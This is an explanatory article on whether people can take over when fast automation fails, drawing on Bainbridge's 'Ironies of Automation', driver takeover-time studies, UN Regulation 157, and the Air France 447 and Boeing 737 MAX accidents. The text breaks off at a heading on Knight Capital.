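# Can people take over when fast, complex automation fails?

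## What is a human fallback, and why might it fail?

Designers of automated systems often keep a person in reserve to take control if the automation fails. On a large cruise ship, for example, a navigation computer steers while an officer stands watch on the bridge, ready to steer by hand. Pilots flying on autopilot, control-room staff at chemical plants, and some drivers of self-steering cars have the same duty. Defenders of this arrangement can point to emergencies that people brought under control. Critics reply that the person can rarely understand the situation in time and mainly serves as someone to blame, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

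In a *human takeover*, a person takes control of a task from automation that has failed or reached its limits. A *fallback* is a person or machine meant to keep a system safe when its normal control no longer works. The *time budget* runs from the call for a takeover, or the first sign of a fault, until harm becomes unavoidable.

Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) describes how a human fallback failed on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, an accident he worked on as an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board. The captain and the staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system. When the ship began to wander and alarms sounded, they raised the steering limit, which silenced the alarms but made the wandering worse. Then they handed the watch to the second mate and left. Within minutes the turns grew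 sharper, and the mate, who did not know about the settings, switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections swung the ship further each time, until it leaned 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured. The two captains ran back to the bridge and steadied the ship.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the mate's predicament long before, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators supervise continuous industrial production, and drew some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate whatever he can and leave them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators must also watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

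Manual skill decays when people do not use it. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its new value with few adjustments, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. Without practice, operators lose their sense of how much to adjust and when, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. He also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction, roughly as the second mate did. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed, so Bainbridge argues that the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

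Knowledge of how the process works fades too. People retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge's example is a school subject that the reader once passed an exam in and has ignored since. Classroom teaching does little to fix this, because operators acquire this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. In 1983 there was already some concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and also report that people lose knowledge of a process through inactivity and then struggle to respond when the technology fails.

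Even an operator who has kept both his skill and his knowledge needs time to build a picture of what the process is doing at that moment. This picture consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions that he has already worked out and can use for his next move. Bainbridge observes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take over, to get a feel for the process. Those operators were in no hurry, so the figure does not measure how long an emergency takeover lasts. In an emergency, an operator who must act at once has to act on minimal information.

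An operator cannot rely on watching alone to stay aware of the plant's current state. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

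Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots regained control within seconds of hitting the water and landed safely in San Francisco.

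Even with perfect attention, nobody can verify in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly if it makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for those decisions.

Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use simulators where that is impossible. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present, which suggests that some operators saw the value of practice. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending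 on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

### How the argument has aged

Strauch concluded in 2017 that the problems were still unresolved. His best evidence is that airline crews in 1984, 2009 and 2013 all left airspeed to the automatic throttle on the approach to landing and stopped checking it. In the 2009 case, near Amsterdam, the crew had selected 144 knots and the speed fell to 107, too slow to stay in the air. Investigators publish reports on such accidents and airlines study them closely, so one would expect training to have eliminated the error after the first.

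The same article reports that accidents had become rarer in aviation, refining and nuclear power. Strauch credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and better training, and says chance may also have played a part. The decline does not refute Bainbridge, because a system can become safer when it needs its human fallback less often, even if that fallback is as weak as before. We also can't tell from a collection of accidents how often takeovers fail, because successful takeovers seldom lead to accident reports.

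Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that the variability of human performance, which engineers treat as a defect, fills the gap between the work designers imagined and the work people actually face. They point to the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about the software that pushed the nose down and so had little chance to adapt to it. They place part of the blame for failed takeovers on whoever withheld the information. Their argument rests on cases and includes no success rates, but it explains why designers find it hard to do without people.

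### Skills, rules and knowledge

Bainbridge drew on a distinction by Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, between three ways in which people control their actions. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) describes these as skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or written procedure, as a cook follows a recipe. In knowledge-based behaviour, no known rule fits, so the person has to work out what to do from an understanding of how the system works. This *knowledge-based reasoning* involves stating a goal, thinking of possible plans, and predicting the effect of each.

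Unforeseen faults call for knowledge-based reasoning almost by definition. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, distinguish frequent events, rare events that designers have prepared for, and events that nobody anticipated. Practice prepares operators for frequent events, and procedures or automatic controls cover the rare ones that designers foresaw, but operators must improvise when an event is unanticipated. Rasmussen quotes testimony to Congress by operators from Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. One operator said the crew had been trying to work out which of several procedures to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening. Rasmussen notes that it is hard to stop looking for a rule even when none exists.

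Reasoning of this kind is slow because it proceeds one step at a time, and it is prone to error because it puts a heavy load on working memory. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had people judge sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. People who used arithmetic were exactly right more often, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely. Those who judged by eye were seldom exactly right, but their answers were always close. Judging sizes is very different from working in a control room, and Vicente and Rasmussen themselves warn against generalising too far from the experiment.

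Their review also includes some encouraging evidence. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues analysed more than a hundred non-routine decisions by experts in fields such as firefighting and military operations, and found that the experts often recognised what to do without comparing options. Even an unusual event can resemble something an experienced person has seen before. But a fire commander can see the fire, while a process plant operator sees only instruments, which the designers chose with particular faults in mind.

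### Who should respond, and how fast

Bainbridge accepted that people can sometimes take over, depending on how quickly a failure develops and how much it costs to stop the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Where stopping is complicated, expensive or dangerous, as with an aircraft in the air, a person or an automatic system must keep the process stable instead. An operator can handle a shutdown if the process can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

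Some failures do harm within a few seconds and without warning. Bainbridge's example is a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. Even an operator with an up-to-date picture of the process could not help, so the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever investment that takes. If engineers cannot provide such a response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process. Strauch takes her phrase "reliable automatic response" to mean a drilled reaction by the operator, but she probably means a response by a machine, since she discusses drilled reactions separately, for slower failures.

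In those slower failures, an operator may be able to "buy time" with a response so well practised that it needs no thought. Bainbridge says the operator must practise often on a realistic simulator, and the designers must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the drills cover every category. If the emergency requires more actions than a person can make in the time available, machines should perform some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

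The nuclear industry has a written standard that sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. The 2019 edition is titled *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*.

In *Item B-17*, a 1982 assessment, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands during the stressful early phase of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on. They assumed that automatic safety controls would fail once in 10,000 demands, which made the controls 100 times less likely to fail than operators at first and 10 times less likely later. These were planning assumptions, and the staff called the uncertainties in the analysis very large, but the pattern agrees with Bainbridge's sorting. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without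 new requirements because it judged that plants had dealt with the concern in other ways, including better operator training, simulators of the specific plant, and emergency procedures based on symptoms. Such procedures let a crew act before it knows the cause, by relying on what Rasmussen would call rules rather than knowledge.

### The time-budget test

Bainbridge's cases share a piece of arithmetic. A human takeover can work only if

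*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time budget.*

Suppose a tank will overflow ten minutes after an alarm sounds. An operator needs one minute to notice the alarm among others, five to work out which valve has stuck, and three to walk to it, close it by hand and check the level. The takeover takes nine minutes and succeeds. If the operator spends two extra minutes on a wrong diagnosis, it takes eleven and the tank overflows.

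Nuclear regulators use a more careful version. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is a guide for judging whether plant staff can carry out safety actions by hand during a fire. It compares the time available, from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody acts, with the time needed to diagnose the problem and carry out the action. Carrying out the action includes fetching equipment, travelling to the right place and checking that the action worked. The guide also distinguishes a *feasible* action from a *reliable* one. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. To show that it is reliable, different crews must succeed repeatedly, with a high success rate, under conditions that vary as they would in a real fire. Much of the disagreement about human fallbacks comes from this difference,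 because one celebrated rescue shows only that the action is feasible.

Whether a person can take over in time also depends on when they recognize the problem. On the 747SP, the engine lost power while the autopilot was still flying the plane. A crew that understood the problem at the first sign would have had time to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand, as pilots learn to do. Much less time remained after the autopilot's alert. Designers can therefore help a human fallback by making the person's work quicker or by making the fault visible earlier.

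When a person cannot meet the test, a machine fallback is an alternative to consider. A *safe halt* automatically stops the system in a state where waiting causes little or no further harm. *Graceful degradation* keeps the system running with fewer functions or at lower speed after part of it fails. Bainbridge objected to this in computers because it can make failures harder to notice. *Automated recovery* returns the system to a safe or normal state without a person's action. A machine fallback must also detect the fault and finish its work within the time budget. It is usually much faster than a person, but it can only carry out a response that somebody designed in advance.

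## How quickly can a driver take back control of a car?

Researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking over from a self-driving car, usually in a simulator. They measured how long people need to notice a problem and begin to act, which is part of the time-budget test.

Most of this work concerns *conditional automation*, which is Level 3 on the scale that the engineering body SAE International uses to grade driving automation. The scale runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions. The driver may look away, perhaps to read or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals them to.

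These requests are routine in Level 3 driving. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues point out in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that bad weather, road works, tunnels, merging traffic and darkness can all fall outside the conditions such a system handles. A Level 3 driver therefore gets fairly regular practice at taking over and still drives by hand on other roads, so the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge is less of a problem. But the driver has seconds to respond, while the plant operators Bainbridge wrote about often had minutes.

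### From the request to the first input

A takeover usually begins with a message on the dashboard and a sound, a vibration or both. The driver has to notice the alert, look up from a phone or book, see what is happening on the road, decide what to do, put their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals, and then steer or brake. These steps overlap, and a driver may grab the wheel while still looking at the dashboard.

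*Takeover time* is the time from the takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first deliberate control input. Researchers often count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal past 10% of its range. Some measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 papers, rejects that measure because it hardly changes from one traffic situation to another; reaching for the wheel seems to be close to a reflex.

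*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023) describes a trial in which thirty people rode in an automated car on public roads and each received four takeover requests. Bazilinskyy and colleagues, summarizing this and similar trials, write that the sequence of drivers' actions depends on where they were looking and what they were doing with their hands when the request came.

### What makes drivers slower

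*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean or median takeover times from these studies averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres in that time.

Takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Near the bottom of the range, people who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign averaged 0.87 seconds. At the top, people had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. The range therefore reflects the tasks researchers set as well as differences between drivers.

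To find out what slows people down, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
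| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Handheld devices slow takeovers because moving the arms from a phone to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if takeovers may be urgent, and that a mounted screen could be safer.

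The first row of the table is harder to interpret, because it shows that drivers who have more time take back control more slowly. Zhang and colleagues refer to the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Someone with 20 seconds to spare may check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before touching the controls, so a long takeover time does not prove that the driver needed that long.

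The same distinction may explain why age had no consistent effect, even though older people generally process information more slowly. Older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to, or they may get less absorbed in other tasks.

Takeover times vary widely when nothing is urgent. Claims Journal (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton, in which 26 people drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour and handed control back and forth in non-critical situations. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

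### How much warning should the car give?

Experiments often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too little for many people, including an early study in which drivers given 7 seconds still had poor awareness of the situation. The studies they tabulate recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. They disagree partly because researchers define success differently. One team wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe and accepted 10 seconds, while another asked elderly drivers, who preferred 45 seconds to 15.

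Speed matters too. One experiment found that a 7-second budget was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose that the car should estimate how long its driver will need and add a margin:

*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.*

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first input. In the studies that recommended a budget and reported takeover times, the first input came after 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget left a further 6 seconds. Takeover time, which researchers measure most often, is therefore less than a third of the recommended budget. In one experiment with buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' limit.

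Predicting takeover time is difficult. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can detect whether a driver is physically ready, and cameras can track where the driver is looking, though the cameras can fail in poor lighting or when their view is blocked. Measuring whether the driver is mentally ready is harder, because heart-rate sensors and similar devices give noisy readings. If the car's estimate of takeover time is too short, the driver may crash, and it becomes harder to decide who is liable.

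Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U-shaped relationship between warning time and takeover outcomes. Outcomes improve as the warning time rises above what the driver needs, then slowly worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long. They sketched this curve from earlier findings and did not fit it to data. They expect safety to stay high with long warnings, so the decline mostly reflects lower comfort and efficiency. However, a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

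*The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* combines several experiments in a high-fidelity simulator. Some drivers failed to resume control whether they had 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds to do so. The success rate was lowest at 4 seconds, but it was also lower at 10 seconds than at 6, 8 or 15. The dip at 10 seconds may be due to some other difference between the experiments. How soon a driver glanced at the road and put a hand on the wheel helped to predict success.

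### The slowest drivers

An average can make a time budget look safer than it is. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' table, older drivers who were reading when the takeover request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Younger drivers who were reading averaged 3.61 seconds.

The table does not give the share of older drivers who needed more than 7 or 10 seconds, but we can estimate it by assuming a shape for the distribution. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. A *lognormal* distribution has such a tail, because it is the logarithms of the times that follow a bell curve. The mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, *μ* and *σ*, come from the reported figures:

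*σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166, so σ ≈ 0.407*

*μ = ln 4.33 − 0.166 / 2 ≈ 1.383*

The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, about 1.38 standard deviations above *μ*, and about 8% of values on a bell curve are higher than that. The logarithm of 10 is 2.303, about 2.26 standard deviations above *μ*, and about 1% of values are higher. In 10,000 such takeovers, roughly 800 drivers would not have touched the controls within 7 seconds, and roughly 120 would not have done so within 10.

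The assumption affects the second figure more than the first. If the times themselves followed a bell curve, about 7% would exceed 7 seconds, nearly the same as before, but only about 0.1% would exceed 10 seconds. Measuring an event that rare takes thousands of takeovers, and many of the experiments had only about 20 participants.

The drivers in this example also faced little urgency, so some of the slow ones may have taken their time and might have reacted faster to an obstacle ahead. But the calculation covers only the driver's first input, and a driver who starts to brake at the very end of the time budget will probably still crash.

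Zhang and colleagues warn against using their mean takeover times to set a safe time budget, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. But they found that takeover times varied more in conditions with a longer mean (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers will be.

### Does the driver understand the scene?

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may respond more slowly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds, but the drivers were trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

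Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be in ordinary driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, and people speed up with repetition. Researchers also left out participants who never responded, because those participants had no takeover time. It is unclear whether these errors cancel out.

Several experiments found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. The second mate of the *Crown Princess* also took the helm promptly but steered badly.

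A more basic problem is that a first input does not show that the driver knows what is happening on the road. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2024) tracked where drivers looked on public roads. After a request to take over, they often looked at the instrument panel first. Their attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving, several times longer than a typical takeover time. The researchers conclude that drivers may take control before they are aware of their surroundings or of a threat.

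After looking back at the road, a driver still needs time to understand the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a view from above and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own car. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

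This was a laboratory task, and drivers don't need to know the position of every car to brake. But a driver who has to change lanes needs to know whether the car behind is closing in, and that kind of judgement took longest. Lu, Happee and de Winter later estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the situation.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied what drivers want to know when they take over. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car on Dutch roads, at a dummy steering wheel with a live view of the road, while a hidden driver simulated the automation in traffic jams. Thinking aloud, the assessors said they wanted to check their surroundings immediately and to know why the car had made the request. Although they were allowed to look away, they generally kept watching the traffic and sometimes intervened before any request came.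 Watching the traffic would make takeovers much easier, but it gives up most of the benefit of Level 3. The study is also a poor guide to how commuters will behave after six uneventful months, because it tested only eight experts, on a short ride, who knew the automation was simulated.

### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems. Drivers may use them only on motorways and similar roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed is 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while coming to an emergency stop. The regulation predates the UN's broader 2026 rules for automated driving systems.

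The regulation's name for a takeover request is a *transition demand*, and it sets out the following sequence:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Any films or games on its built-in screens stop.
2. After 4 seconds at the latest, the car escalates the demand and adds a warning that the driver can feel. It keeps driving in the meantime.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be in its own lane.

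For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres during the 10 seconds and about 160 more while braking at the normal limit, so the demand must begin more than half a kilometre before the event. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres are enough.

When something unexpected appears, such as a load falling off a lorry, the car must demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake by itself, as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate. The rules follow Bainbridge's advice to leave the fastest emergencies to a machine. If a driver misses an ordinary 10-second demand, the car stops, so the 1% of slow responses in the example above would not mean a crash in 1% of takeovers.

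The exception is a severe failure of the car or the automated system. The minimum risk manoeuvre may then begin immediately. Because the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, it only has to aim to make a safe handover possible. The driver therefore has no guaranteed time to prepare when they may be needed most.

The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available. Within the last 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two kinds of signs that the driver is, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

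During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The attention check addresses part of the problem Pipkorn and colleagues found, but a camera can only detect where someone is looking.

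The UN has since amended the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) describes one change, which mainly restricts where cars may change lanes by themselves.

### Google's decision and the Level 3 market

More than a decade ago, Google's self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, gave up on handing control back to the driver and decided to develop cars that never need a driver to take over. In the early 2010s it had let employees use a car that drove itself on motorways, on the condition that they watched the road. According to the company, one of them turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was going 65 miles per hour. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had also filmed people putting on make-up and napping. He said it was hard for them to take over because they had lost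 track of what was going on around them.

The employees had been told to keep watching, so the trial shows how quickly people stop paying attention to a system that seems to work, but not how well they would have responded to a clear request with 10 seconds' notice. Google's public account gives anecdotes but no takeover times. Google's decision still deserves some weight because it was costly and was made by people who had seen the recordings.

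The recent retreat from Level 3 is weaker evidence. In 2026 Mercedes and BMW stopped offering their Level 3 systems, Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot, in new models. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that manufacturers who paused Level 3 cited low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow range of conditions in which the systems work. Some said the pause was temporary and that they planned to bring Level 3 back or go straight to Level 4, where the car doesn't need a human to take over within its permitted conditions.

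Bazilinskyy and colleagues think that frequent takeover requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers engaged contributed to the setbacks. That is plausible, since few people will pay thousands of euros for a system that keeps interrupting them. But the requests can annoy even drivers who take over successfully every time, so poor sales are weak evidence about how well people can take over.

Other companies are moving in the opposite direction. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would introduce "eyes-off" motorway driving in 2028, beginning with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Ford said in January 2026 that it was also aiming for 2028, with a system for its planned range of cheaper electric vehicles. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, a Changan model for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox model for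 certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

These plans and permits don't show how often drivers respond in time either. The best evidence would be a count of transition demands on real roads and how many of them ended with the car stopping itself. Regulation 157 already requires cars to record interactions between the system and the driver, so manufacturers should be able to produce this count.

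## Why does understanding a fault take longer than reacting to it?

A driver who takes the wheel before understanding the scene can at least look at the road. Pilots flying over the ocean at night, or staff at a stockbroker whose computers make more than a thousand trades a second, can't see the fault and have to infer it from their instruments and from what the machine does. Official reports on an Air France flight, two Boeing 737 MAX flights and the broker Knight Capital describe people who saw that something was wrong and acted, but understood the fault too late or never.

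Accident reports like these can't show how often people misread a fault, but the flight recorders and trading records show how the people involved spent their time.

### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Almost four hours after take-off, the aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge.

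Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The engines and control surfaces still worked. Pilots who lose their speed readings in cruise are supposed to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust while they find the right procedure. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled.

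A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when the angle at which it meets the air, called the *angle of attack*, is too steep. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to recover by lowering the nose.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot in the right-hand seat says he has the controls. He pulls the nose up and makes large corrections to the left and right. |
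| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds. He begins to read out the messages on the central display. |
| 20–30 s | He notices that they are climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend. The nose comes down, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
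| About 1 min | All three airspeed displays work again and agree with one another. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. Within seconds the stall warning stops. |
| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The stall warning starts again. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. Everyone on board dies. |

The crew did very well by the usual measure of takeover time. They took control almost at once, and both co-pilots remarked on the loss of airspeed about ten seconds later. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

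The original fault lasted only about a minute. After that, the crew's problem was the stall their reaction had caused. The BEA found that lowering the nose nine seconds into the continuous warning would still have brought the aircraft back within its limits. A minute later, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

The stall warning then became misleading. It depended on the measured angle of attack, and the aircraft's computers were designed to discard that measurement whenever the airspeed reading fell below 60 knots. The reading fell that low in the deep stall, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning.

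This reversal probably didn't cause the crash, because the BEA thinks it was already too late to regain control. But it helps explain why the captain, who entered the cockpit just before the warning stopped, did not recognise the stall either. He had also missed the earlier events, and his colleagues could only tell him that they had lost control and tried everything.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either angle-of-attack sensor gave a high enough reading, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

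Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to turn off electric control of the stabiliser with two cutout switches and adjust it by hand.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabiliser by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes what the company expected pilots to do. They would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and counter the movement straight away, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which they had memorised a procedure, and use the cutout switches.

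Boeing relied on Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that assumes "immediate action" by the pilot. The passage the NTSB quotes doesn't define "immediate" in seconds, but it assumes that strong control forces will not last for any significant time. On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic".

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would have set off several other alerts at the same time. A sensor fault triggered MCAS on both flights that crashed and on an earlier one that landed. The NTSB took its accounts of these flights from the preliminary accident reports.

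In October 2018, on the flight before the first 737 MAX crash, a Lion Air jet's left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and it shook for the whole flight. The speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. Once the flaps were in, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered this and several more nose-down movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. He turned it back on, found that the problem returned almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed.

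Lion Air 610 took off on 29 October 2018 in the same aircraft, with the same fault but a different crew. This crew also countered the first movements. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew trimmed it back up each time, but the last few corrections were incomplete. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

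Soon after Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds after it stopped, the captain corrected part of the movement. After MCAS acted a second time, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set for nose-down flight, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

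The Lion Air 610 crew countered the same nose-down movement more than 20 times, so they noticed it and knew how to reverse it. But nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that they recognised it as a runaway stabiliser. One reason may be that the movement was intermittent. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped after about ten seconds and started again after a pause.

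*Safety board*, a 2019 Associated Press article by Koenig and Krisher, reported Boeing's view that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The crew that landed partly supports this view, because they faced the same alerts and found the right switches, though only after several activations. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. It did not measure how many seconds the alerts delayed the pilots, and it said when it released the report that it had not analysed their actions.

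### Knight Capital

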